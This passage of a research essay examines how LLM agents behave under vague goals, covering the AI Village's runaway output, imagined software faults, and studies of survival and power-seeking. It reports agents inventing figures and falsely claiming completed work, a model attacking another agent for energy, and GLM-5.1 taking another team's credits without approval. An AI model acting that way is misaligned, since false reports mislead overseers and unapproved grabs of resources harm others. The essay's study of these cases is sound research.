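Agent 12 deliberately avoided repeating itself. It chose figures that had a familiar name and weren't on its list, so its idea of what counted as different came from human language. A program that scored novelty by the positions of the cubes would have no reason to prefer a sailboat to a random scatter. It would never run out of new arrangements, since even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 3 × 10²² ways to arrange twelve identical cubes, but nearly all of them would look random. Agent 12's variety also depended on having the list. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues, which sometimes failed to record its tasks, repeated them.

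An agent rewarded for learning progress would have stuck with an activity only while its predictions were improving. Agent 1's work on throwing fits this fairly well. After its first discovery, it varied the timing of the throw, and later it tested whether the effect added to the height of a platform. Its juggling also got steadily harder, from one cube in hour 6 to a cube, the rock and the ring in the air together in hour 28. Drawing fits badly, because after a dozen figures an agent has little left to learn about putting cubes on the ground. An agent rewarded for learning progress would have moved on long before the twenty-fifth.

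Agent 12 also counts against the prediction that agents repeat themselves once easy novelty runs out. It settled into drawing within its first few hours, when it had never been on a platform or reached the Spire. The idle loops in the researchers' longer sessions fit the rival explanation, that a long context encourages repetition, because hourly resets helped. But each reset also restored the island, so the fresh objects may have contributed. Resetting only the context or only the island would separate the two causes.

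Agent 12 tried a jump, measured a lift of about two centimetres and marked the result as verified. Its notes then discouraged it from jumping while walking, the one experiment that could have corrected its mistake about jumping. A bonus for rarely visited places, based on a simple visit count, might have helped because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about those places. The hilltops would have kept their full bonus for all thirty hours.

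## What do agents with computers and the internet do with a loose goal?

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Each agent there has its own computer and internet access, and shares a group chat with agents built on other companies' models. The agents on the island had a few objects to move around and nobody to talk to. AI Digest usually sets the Village a new goal about every week, and it sometimes asks the agents to choose a goal themselves.

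### How the Village works

The Village began with four agents working two hours each weekday. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes how it grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* gives the organisers' account of the set-up. Before each action, the agent receives basic instructions, its current goal, its own notes, and the latest chat messages and actions. It then takes one action, such as clicking a button or running a command. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts it to save anything useful to its notes and start again with a fresh context. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, and the agent shortens them when they get too long. The strongest model from each leading developer works in a chat room called #best, and the rest share #rest.

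An organiser opens each goal with a kickoff message and typically sends one to four more during the week. Until the summer of 2025, members of the public could also write in the chat. All the agents use nearly the same scaffold, which avoids one problem with the island study, where each company's model ran in its own coding assistant. The organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence.

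However, most models have only one copy in the Village. According to the organisers' blog, AI Village, this makes it impossible to separate a model's habits from the effects of whatever happens to be in that copy's notes.

The records may also be inaccurate. Claude models write the weekly summaries, and each summary carries a warning about inaccuracies. In August 2025, the agents competed to complete as many computer games as possible, and AI Digest named Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing a game of Mahjong Solitaire. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith found that the agent had never matched a pair of tiles. The summary was apparently based on the agent's own claim. The large numbers that agents announced in later weeks may have reached the summaries in the same way. Researchers can check those numbers against the transcripts, of which AI Digest has released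 over a year's worth.

### Weeks of free choice

The table shows some of what the agents did in four weeks when they could choose.

| Week | What some agents chose | What they had by the end |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The number puzzle 2048 (Claude Opus 4), Sudoku (Claude Opus 4.1), a newsletter (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a search for a missing spreadsheet (o3) | Eight newsletter articles and no spreadsheet |
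| October 2025 | Computer-generated art (Claude Sonnet 4.5), an archive of AI papers (GPT-5), a bot to fetch NASA's daily astronomy picture (o3) | Six artworks, several timelines, a news digest and a bot that still failed |
| December 2025 | Letters about consciousness (Claude Opus 4.5), a dashboard of the agents' activity (DeepSeek-V3.2), an empty inbox (GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) | The dashboard, some emptied inboxes and an 11,000-word guide to managing memory |
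| February 2026 | A handbook and a history of the Village (Claude Opus 4.6), essays on how agents work together (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | All three, plus a directory of the agents' websites |

Several of these choices continued earlier work. The August week came straight after the games competition, in which Opus 4 had mostly played 2048 and Opus 4.1 had ended with Sudoku. o3 had spent nearly all of that competition looking for the same spreadsheet. Binksmith attributes this partly to how o3 kept its notes. It added the new goal without removing its old tasks, and later treated those tasks as current. AI Digest reports that o3 kept searching during the August week until the organisers told it that the spreadsheet had never existed. It then created a "reconstructed" version for the other agents to fill in from memory.

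Other choices came from the organisers' suggestions. In December, two agents made emptying an inbox their main project, although AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) had offered it only as a side task.

Agents kept writing documents even after the organisers asked them in October to avoid documents and spreadsheets. Opus 4.1 wrote a framework for AI ethics and governance and a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days, according to AI Digest. In several of these weeks, agents spent many hours cataloguing supposed software faults, most of which were their own mistakes.

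By February 2026, many of the projects were about the Village itself. Szeider's agents may have written about themselves because they had little else to work with. The Village agents had the whole internet, but their prompts were mostly their own notes and one another's messages, so they had more material on the Village than on any other subject. They also had limited contact with the outside world. When Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers that week, it found that it had no contact list and that its account couldn't send email outside the Village.

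### The essays and the event log

Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined midway through the February week and began a series of essays with titles such as "The Coordination Cliff" and "The Forgetting Problem". AI Digest reports that it wrote 52 essays in a single day, but its more detailed summary lists 24 on the first day and 28 on the second, which seems more likely. In the thirtieth essay, the agent argued that the Village needed a synthesis more than another essay, and it then wrote 22 more. It did attempt a synthesis in the last one, but admitted there that it was "synthesizing a series I mostly haven't read".

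Claude Opus 4.6 expanded a handbook on how the Village works from 7 sections to more than 45 in one day. The handbook, which reached about 16,500 lines, repeated a mistaken belief that only administrators could publish websites through GitHub, the service where the agents store their code. When Opus 4.6 discovered the mistake the next day, it had to correct 18 files. Kozobarich finds that the agents often write guides without pointing newcomers to them, and list lessons that they later have to relearn.

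The event log, a dated record of the Village's history, turned out better. About a dozen agents added entries to one file at the same time, and each announced which entry numbers it would use so that they wouldn't overwrite one another. The log grew from 276 entries to 487 in one or two days (the summaries disagree). At first, many entries were dated January 2025, before the Village existed. The agents collected more than a hundred confirmed dates from transcripts and worked out that day N falls N − 1 days after 2 April 2025. They used this rule to correct the log, and GPT-5.2 then found 34 entries that were still wrong.

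The log also grew quickly, and it took most of the Village's agents most of a working day. But each entry had a date that other agents could check, and several of them looked for errors. Nobody could check in a similar way whether the forty-first essay was worth writing.

### Six hundred thousand secrets

The clearest case of runaway growth began on 27 April 2026. In *Build your own interactive world!* (2026), AI Digest asked each agent in #rest and #best to make a web page that people could explore and leave a permanent mark on. The #rest agents had just finished another free-choice week, and the #best agents had been raising money for charity. AI Digest suggested that the agents think about what visitors might discover, how visitors would get around, and how to test whether the world worked for them. It also encouraged the agents to follow their own vision and not be swayed by one another.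 Finally, it asked for the most "awesome, sprawling, delightful and expressive world" they could make, and told them to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week!"

Most agents had something online within hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made The Drift, a field of stars where visitors could leave marks, and Claude Opus 4.6 made The Liminal Archive, a series of chambers about consciousness. On the second day, an organiser told them that most of their worlds were "fairly ordinary websites" and that the team had imagined "expansive spaces", perhaps in two or three dimensions. Within hours, the agents added maps to pan across, areas hidden by fog, and keyboard controls. Claude Opus 4.7 turned its site into a harbour where visitors could steer a yellow submarine past a whale, a kraken and a shipwreck, and it kept adding sea creatures for days.

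Other worlds grew differently. Within two days, Claude Opus 4.5 increased the number of "secrets" in its Edge Garden from 165 to 600,000. The Drift grew from 275 pages to 1,000, then 10,000, and finally 70,000 "stations". The Liminal Archive reached 4,000 chambers, and Claude Haiku 4.5's site reached 2,400 pages.

The agents worked four hours a day that week, so 600,000 secrets in two days comes to about 21 a second, and a program must have generated nearly all of them. Viewing every secret for ten seconds would take a visitor 69 days nonstop. According to the summary, each chamber of The Liminal Archive had its own text and animation, but building 4,000 chambers in 20 hours allows an average of only 18 seconds for each, with little time to improve any of them.

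DeepSeek-V3.2 began with its own world, the Pattern Archive, but soon tried to get the other agents to connect theirs to it. It announced worlds that didn't exist, such as "Helix Garden", and invented adoption figures. On the last day it declared an "ecosystem crisis" because adoption had stalled at 7 of 14 worlds, and began a countdown. The script it wanted the others to install kept returning a "not found" error. GPT-5.1 replied politely that it was keeping its own projects separate.

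### Were the agents counting or obeying?

The agents may have focused on increasing a number that week because they couldn't tell whether a world was delightful. Kozobarich describes the general problem as a lack of stable signals that a goal is complete. Agents make up their own signals, often the wrong ones.

The simpler explanation is that the agents did as they were told. The kickoff asked for expansion all week, and the organiser's correction asked for expansive spaces. An agent that took these requests literally would have good reason to add another 10,000 stations. The agents did pay attention to the organisers, since they redesigned their worlds within hours of the correction. But the kickoff had also asked them to consider visitors, and the worlds that grew fastest followed the request for size at the expense of the others. Obedience therefore explains part of the behaviour, but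 the agents behind those worlds mostly obeyed the request that a program could satisfy most easily.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same week without the sentence about expanding. If the agents were only obeying that sentence, most of the growth should disappear. A stricter version would limit each world to twenty places and ask the agents to spend the week improving them. An agent that follows instructions would improve the twenty places, while one that looks for a number to increase might start counting features or revisions. People who didn't know which version was which could also compare each world's second-day and final versions to see whether growth had improved it. Each agent would have to work alone, because in the real week the agents announced their milestones in a shared chat and may have been competing.

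Some cases suggest that obedience doesn't fully explain what agents do. An instruction to expand a world wouldn't explain DeepSeek's adoption figures. The February kickoff asked agents to keep taking actions, but not to write dozens of essays in a series. Kozobarich describes an experiment outside the Village in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time on procedure than on policy.

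Growth doesn't always involve a number, either. In 2025, the Village agents discussed how they might use a tool for asking people to perform physical tasks. One proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous one. The agents may therefore have a general habit of elaborating, which is most visible in counts because a count has no natural limit. The same property led novelty search astray.

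Lacking a good signal that the task is done can also make an agent stop too soon. After a series of short sessions with technical problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly said it would make progress and then quit 80 minutes early.

The 2025 agents produced little, such as six artworks or eight articles in a week. This might reflect a healthier attitude to quantity, or they may have had the same tendency to produce in bulk but lacked the ability to generate thousands of pages. They did much of their work by clicking through websites, often unsuccessfully.

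### Four months of maximising

In the week of 29 June 2026, the agents in #rest pursued individual goals. AI Digest reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,000 short essays in one working day, or one every 27 seconds. Other agents worked on things people might use. GLM-5.2 built a site that pairs Chinese proverbs with counterparts from other cultures, and repaired faults in the Village's shared code.

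From 6 July to 6 November, AI Digest gave each agent its own goal to maximise. Twenty-two agents started, and more joined later. The table shows some of the totals they reached.

| Agent | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A website on animal welfare | 122,729 pages |
| GLM-5.2 | An atlas of AI wellbeing | 81,364 "patterns" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | A ledger of completed work | More than 54,000 "jobs" |
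| Claude Opus 4.8 | Publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems | 4,634 poems |
| Claude Opus 5 | Disproving mathematical conjectures | About 480 disproofs |

These goals asked for a maximum, so the high totals again partly reflect agents doing what they were told. An automated message also prodded agents that seemed idle, which would encourage constant output. An organiser switched the message off in August, according to AI Digest, but the totals kept rising, and work on the book of poems didn't begin until late October.

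Opus 4.8's goal was to help all the other agents achieve theirs, but it measured its progress in poems published and ended up mostly publishing the work of one agent. In its own review, quoted in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it wrote, "So my proxy (poems shipped, flawlessly) never drifted; the goal did." It also conceded that only 4,631 of the poems were distinct. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but here other agents had audited its history and corrected its claims downwards.

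DeepSeek-V3.2 had to maximise its relationships with agents outside the Village, and it awarded itself points for them. AI Digest recounts that other agents repeatedly warned it about scoring relationships, and that it apologised but kept counting. For about a week it congratulated almost no one, to protect a percentage it had invented. It also reported posting seven technical comments on other people's software projects, but Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had been posted. DeepSeek then lowered its own score from 98 to about 30.

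Claude Opus 5 also kept a tally, but much more carefully. Many of its conjectures were about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). These conjectures typically claim that something is true of every graph of a certain kind, so a single counterexample disproves them, and a program can check the counterexample. Other agents regularly reran Opus 5's checking programs and compared the results. Opus 5 labelled some findings as counting "ZERO" because they only refined an earlier result, and it publicly retracted disproofs that were later found to be wrong. Its safeguard against duplicates once stopped it from recounting two of its own disproofs, the 46th time it had caught such a mistake.

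Opus 5 was newer than most of the models, so its care might come from the model rather than the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better comparison because it did both kinds of work. It invented relationship scores, but it was useful when it reran Opus 5's checks, where a result either matched or didn't. It still made mistakes there, such as running the wrong script, but a rerun exposed them. This suggests that a count does less harm when each item has to pass a test that someone else can repeat.

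Agents have also produced large totals when the goal was happiness, which has no obvious unit. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a "maximize your joy" streak in which The Liminal Archive reached 44,363 chambers. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 celebrated a millionth "field note" during what it called Joy Week, according to its session notes in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*. This is closer to the test of obedience, since joy doesn't require more chambers. But "maximize" still means as much as possible, and Opus 4.6 had started the archive in April under instructions to expand it.

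### Older and newer models

Newer models in the Village have lost some of the habits of older ones. AI Village's review of 2025 reports that o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets or on resources it had imagined, such as a phone or a budget, and that GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, when it was really misclicking. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress, although it had odd habits of its own and once emptied its inbox by archiving every message.

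Newer agents also get more done. When the goal was to build a museum of the Village's year, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. But doing more didn't always bring better results. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares a 2025 charity campaign that raised about $2,000 with a 2026 campaign in which more capable agents made better websites and a promotional video but raised $510. The organisers mainly blame a smaller human audience, since human viewers were the main source of donations in 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models. They also mention a small blogging site for agents where Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

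Other agents make all these comparisons harder to interpret. When o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people, the others believed it, and the Village lost more than eight hours. In the games competition, agents copied one another's choices. When the organisers later repeated that goal without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it tried. This resembles the potion game, where GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept making it. Some of the variety in the Village may therefore come from agents influencing one another.

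Newer models also repeat themselves. In November 2026, an organiser told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its posts on Twitter had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting. It accepted, then spent the rest of the day publishing a work called "Architecture of Friction", hundreds of chapters at a time.

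## Do language model agents get stuck on noise?

Among language model agents, the closest parallel so far to the noisy TV problem comes from the AI Village, where agents spent days investigating apparent software bugs that were mostly their own mistakes.

### Faults that weren't there

The first serious case arose in summer 2025 under a fairly definite goal, to make the most profit from an online shop. AI Village's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, with corrections from the organisers. Gemini reported that a "Publish" button didn't respond, that a paint program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that it couldn't reach its own files. According to the organisers, it mostly misclicked or filled in fields wrongly and then blamed the system, though its terminal did have a real fault at one point.

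On 9 July, Gemini published its plea for help. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, quotes its description of a machine in "advanced, cascading failure". Gemini had already emailed the organisers but ignored their reply. The next day, the organisers found that it was clicking in the wrong places and restarted its computer. Gemini uploaded its T-shirt with five days of the competition left and made four sales. By AI Village's count, it spent two weeks convinced it was trapped, which came to 20 to 30 hours of running time because the agents then worked two or three hours each weekday.

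In the free week of late August, documenting the faults became a project in itself. AI Digest reports that Gemini wrote "State of the Platform" reports and complained that a navigation bug was stopping it from documenting bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 declared 13 Sudoku puzzles in a row impossible. On the last day, the agents spent an hour trying to share two screenshots. One agent could open the files and four others got error messages. The agents called this "the most powerful, undeniable evidence of non-deterministic platform failure", but ordinary file permissions could have produced the same result.

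According to AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, an organiser warned the agents about these supposed bugs in September. A week later, in AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, o3 admitted to blaming bugs by reflex instead of trying simpler checks, and Gemini admitted something similar. At the start of the October free week, the organiser told the agents that the bugs were "not real" and asked them to work on something else. They mostly did, but they kept blaming the software. AI Digest says Gemini tried four collaboration tools that week and reported critical bugs in all of them.

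By December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro were cataloguing faults again, in an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". On the second day of that free week, the organiser told the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from their own wrong inputs, and that these two models were especially prone to misreading it. They stopped work on the atlas, and AI Digest reports that Gemini 3 Pro instead wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", which included the law "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clumsy after the correction, and spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file, which finally arrived in 24 pieces through the chat.

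It also wore off. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary in its system, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how Gemini searched the web for a tool to change its firewall, got results, and concluded that the adversary must be filtering by keyword. The other agents persuaded it to fetch a web page from the command line and to simulate installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory.

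A week later, Gemini still had the retraction in its notes, but it now blamed its difficulties on bugs instead of attacks. In November 2026, it reported that a project's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing was flawed. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* adds that the model's trouble with browsers and text input was real, but that it blamed the tool before checking.

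### How far the comparison holds

These episodes most resemble the version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent has a remote control. The agent produced the unexpected screens by clicking, then spent days on them.

But nothing rewarded the agents for being surprised, and language models often don't pursue something just because it is surprising, as Engländer and colleagues showed with their planted solutions. Perhaps agents pay more attention to faults because faults block what they are trying to do, while unexpected shortcuts don't. How much a model reasons also seems to matter. On command-line tasks, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of planted solutions from 11% to 37%.

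The Village's surprises also differed from static because the agents could have learned to predict them. In October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept losing images it had attached to posts on Twitter. It eventually worked out that the X button removed the image, and that it had to click on the preview and then save. Static has no such rule to learn. Still, an agent that can't tell where it has clicked may find even a regular interface unpredictable, so the difference depends partly on the agent's ability.

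Persistent memory was probably a large part of why Gemini stayed stuck. According to AI Village's review of 2025, Gemini logged repeated errors in its notes during the shop competition, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. This is almost the reverse of the noisy TV problem, in which static holds a surprise-seeking agent's attention because the agent keeps failing to predict it. Gemini predicted more failures, and each misclick seemed to confirm its prediction.

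A made-up example shows why the log was poor evidence. Suppose an agent thinks a network blockade and its own clumsiness are equally likely causes of its failed clicks, and that a click would fail 60% of the time in either case. Failed clicks then leave the odds even, no matter how many the agent logs. Fetching a page from the command line is a better test. If it would work 5% of the time under a blockade and 95% of the time otherwise, one success cuts the probability of a blockade from 50% to 5%. An agent rewarded for information gain would have run this test early, but Gemini ran it only after weeks, when other agents insisted.

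The Village had only one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it's unclear how much of the agent's behavior came from the model and how much from its notes. Gemini 3 Pro, which had its own notes, also invented causes for its difficulties. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, one of the project's researchers, recalls that Gemini 3 Pro asked a human to make themself a cup of coffee, then returned to a tournament believing that this had sped up its interface. But the two models shared a chat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. Running isolated copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without its old notes would help separate the model's influence from that of the notes.

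### Noise and repeated measurements

Controlled experiments can show whether noise makes an agent keep returning to the same option. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested five models in simulated laboratory campaigns, each with 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The models could use each measurement on a new candidate or on one they had already chosen. Each reading had a random error, typically about 7% of the true value. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on repeats. Simple programs that picked better candidates used 23% to 38% on repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly above that range at 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was below it at 14%.

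To isolate the effect of noise, Karim and Keon gave the three agents that had repeated measurements most often a fixed history of results and asked each to choose the next four measurements. The prompt stated whether the readings were exact or noisy.

| Model | Repeats with exact readings | Repeats with noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 95% |
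| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56% | 94% |

Noise clearly made the models return to familiar candidates, but returning made sense because another reading could improve their estimate of a candidate's true value. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so four readings halve it. Watching more static, by contrast, teaches nothing. All the candidates were also noisy, so the models never chose between a noisy option and a predictable one.

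Repeating an exact measurement is harder to justify than repeating a noisy one. In full campaigns with exact readings, about half to nearly all of the same three models' measurements were still repeats, depending on the model and prompt. An observer could easily mistake this for a fascination with noise, but Karim and Keon attribute the repeats to a shortage of ideas about what to try next. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced repeats in all three, while a tidy summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. In campaigns based on data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different candidates without the list, and DeepSeek tried 2.4.

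### When false feedback helped

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a case where noise seemed to get an agent unstuck. Their agents had to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and some positions stop other parts from moving. The agent has 20 steps to discover enough of these hidden dependencies to move a target part.

The experiment began with a real lockbox and a robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1. The model solved 80% of trials whether it saw photographs or received the exact position of every part. It misread the outcome of an action about 22% of the time with ordinary photographs and 5% with exact positions, yet it reached 80% in fewer steps with the photographs (11, compared with 15). With only ten trials of each kind, the difference in steps could be chance. Zenkri and Brock suspected the misreadings were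 helping, so they built a simulation where they could add errors deliberately.

GPT-4o chose which part of a simulated lockbox to move and then received a report of the result. With a fixed probability, the report stated the opposite of what had happened, but the lockbox itself was unaffected. GPT-4o completed 30 trials at each of seven error rates, from 0% to 60%. It solved 23.3% of the puzzles when every report was true. It did best when 40% of the reports were false, solving roughly 20 out of 30, about 2.85 times as many.

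If a part is equally likely to move or stay put, a report that is always right about which happened gives 1 bit of information. A report that is wrong 40% of the time gives only 1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.03 bits. Better reasoning from the feedback is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports broke up loops. When the agent tries a part that won't move, a true report leaves the described state unchanged. The model then reads nearly the same description as before and tends to repeat its choices, such as trying parts A, B and C and then A, B and C again. A false report that A has moved changes the description, which may prompt the model to try something else. With only four parts, a different choice has a fair chance of being useful.

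The results fit this account. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all reports were true, and that share was around 26% lower when 40% of reports were false. Success also tended to be lower at error rates with more loops, with a correlation of −0.69. But they used only false reports to break the loops, so the correlation doesn't prove that fewer loops caused the success. They could test this by keeping every report true and adding an occasional random action. Testing an agent that always chose at random would also show how much of the puzzle luck can solve.

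The improvement from 7 solved puzzles to about 20 is too large to dismiss easily, but 30 trials per error rate are too few to establish that 40% is the best rate. The experiment used one puzzle layout and two OpenAI models that were already old in 2026, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge. The agents also couldn't choose whether to face the noise, so the experiment can't show whether they would seek it out.

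### A direct test

There seems to be no published noisy-TV test of language model agents. *AgentNoiseBench* measures how well agents complete tasks under noise, and *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that random documents sharply reduce reasoning models' accuracy. Both test whether noise interferes with a task, not whether it attracts an agent that is free to ignore it. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) compares how often agents retry the same key and box when keys are reliable and when they are unreliable, but retrying a key that sometimes fails can be sensible.

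A direct test could give an agent three tools with neutral names, listed in a different order in each run. Each call would return ten words from the same list of 16. One tool would choose every word at random. Another would choose each word by a hidden rule based on the previous two. Learning what follows each of the 256 possible pairs should take dozens of calls. The third would always return the same ten words. The agent would be free to stop, because an automatic message telling it to continue would make the number of calls hard to interpret.

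Researchers would first check that the model can learn the rule from its context. They could copy the transcript at several points and have the model predict the next word from each copy, which wouldn't disturb the original run. Its accuracy should improve for the rule-based tool but stay at about 1 in 16 for the random one.

The main measure would be each tool's share of each successive block of 50 calls. Le and colleagues similarly counted how often their agents chose to watch television as training went on. The table shows what different explanations predict.

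| What guides the agent | Random tool | Rule-based tool | Constant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Growing share | Share falls as the agent learns | Share soon falls |
| Learning progress | Share soon falls | High share until the agent has learned the rule | Share soon falls |
| Habit | High share if used early | High share if used early | High share if used early |
| No preference | About a third | About a third | About a third |

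An agent could reasonably show some early interest in the random tool, since most tools people give to agents have a purpose. An agent attracted to noise would still favour the tool after hundreds of calls, despite plenty of evidence that there was nothing to learn from it.

Half of the agents would be told only "do what you want", and the other half would also be told to be curious. If only the second group kept returning to the random tool, the instruction to be curious would be the likely cause. Another version could imitate the remote control by making the random tool respond to a word the agent types. The reply would still be random, but the agent might take it as an answer to its word and keep trying new ones.

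The Village suggests one more comparison. Researchers could clear the context every 50 calls and erase the notes of only some agents. A third group would start with a false note that the random text contains a hidden code. If mistaken explanations hold agents' attention more strongly than noise does, this group should spend the most time on the random tool.

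## Do vague goals lead agents to seek power or cause harm?

An agent with an open-ended goal might gather resources, resist shutdown or harm people even though nobody asked it to, which is a more serious worry than wasting time cataloguing imaginary bugs.

### Why almost any goal might call for power

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. More energy and matter would help it play more, so it has a reason to take those too, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to others.

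*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a general version of this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to its final goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is an example, at least for an agent whose final goal extends into the future.

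The argument weakens when the goal is very vague. One way to measure an agent's reason to keep running is

P(success if it runs) − P(success if it stops).

An agent told to write a novel might have an 80% chance of finishing if it keeps running and no chance if it stops, so it has a reason to keep running. If its goal is "do what you want", every outcome counts as success, so running longer doesn't raise its chances, and neither does extra money or computing power. An agent told to "do something kind" has a reason to keep running only until it has done one kind act. Goals to maximize something are more dangerous, because another hour or another computer can always add to the total.

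However, an agent may replace a vague goal with a definite one. When Village agents could choose what to do, some settled on projects such as expanding a handbook, which more computing time would have helped. Omohundro expected powerful systems to clarify their own goals, because a system that modifies itself needs to know what the changes should achieve. But this argument assumes that the system already has a definite goal, though its designers may have encoded it in a complicated way.

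An agent that hasn't yet chosen what to pursue might also have a reason to keep its options open, since money would be useful for most of the things it could choose. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and argues that even randomly chosen desires would bias its choices, including towards preserving those desires. But that agent has definite desires, unlike an agent whose goal is vague.

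Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. This objection applies to precise goals too. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. Showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity takes a much stronger argument than showing that they would seek some power.

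Language models seem to apply values beyond the goal they are given. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since models don't always do what they say is right.

The thesis also predicts little when an agent's options all offer about the same amount of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis becomes more predictive for agents that have a chance of gaining near-absolute power. Szeider's agents never asked for more capabilities, but they had little opportunity to gain power.

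### Measuring survival and resource-seeking

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents no objective. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, and they died when they ran out. The prompt described the world and the available actions, which could include sharing energy with another agent or killing it and taking its energy.

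In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Neither could last more than 20 steps without the other's energy. In another version, the prompt called the situation a game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
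| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The figures imply about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials of the original version and one trial of the game version. Even that difference could be due to chance. Still, the results don't fit the idea that all models share a survival instinct, because several never attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away.

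Agents didn't always keep collecting food when it was plentiful. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which could equally be curiosity or a search for resources.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten newer models on seven realistic computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts involved gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, while others were ordinary rule-breaking. Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

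| Change to the basic version | Effect on how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 points |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 points |
| Say that success is critical | No change |

Making the rule vague raised the number from 4 runs in 210 to about 14. The researchers did not make the goal vague, so this shows that agents may exploit unclear limits, but not that vague goals make them seek power. Blocking the official route had a much larger effect, but a blocked route matters only when an agent has something definite to finish. In one such run, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

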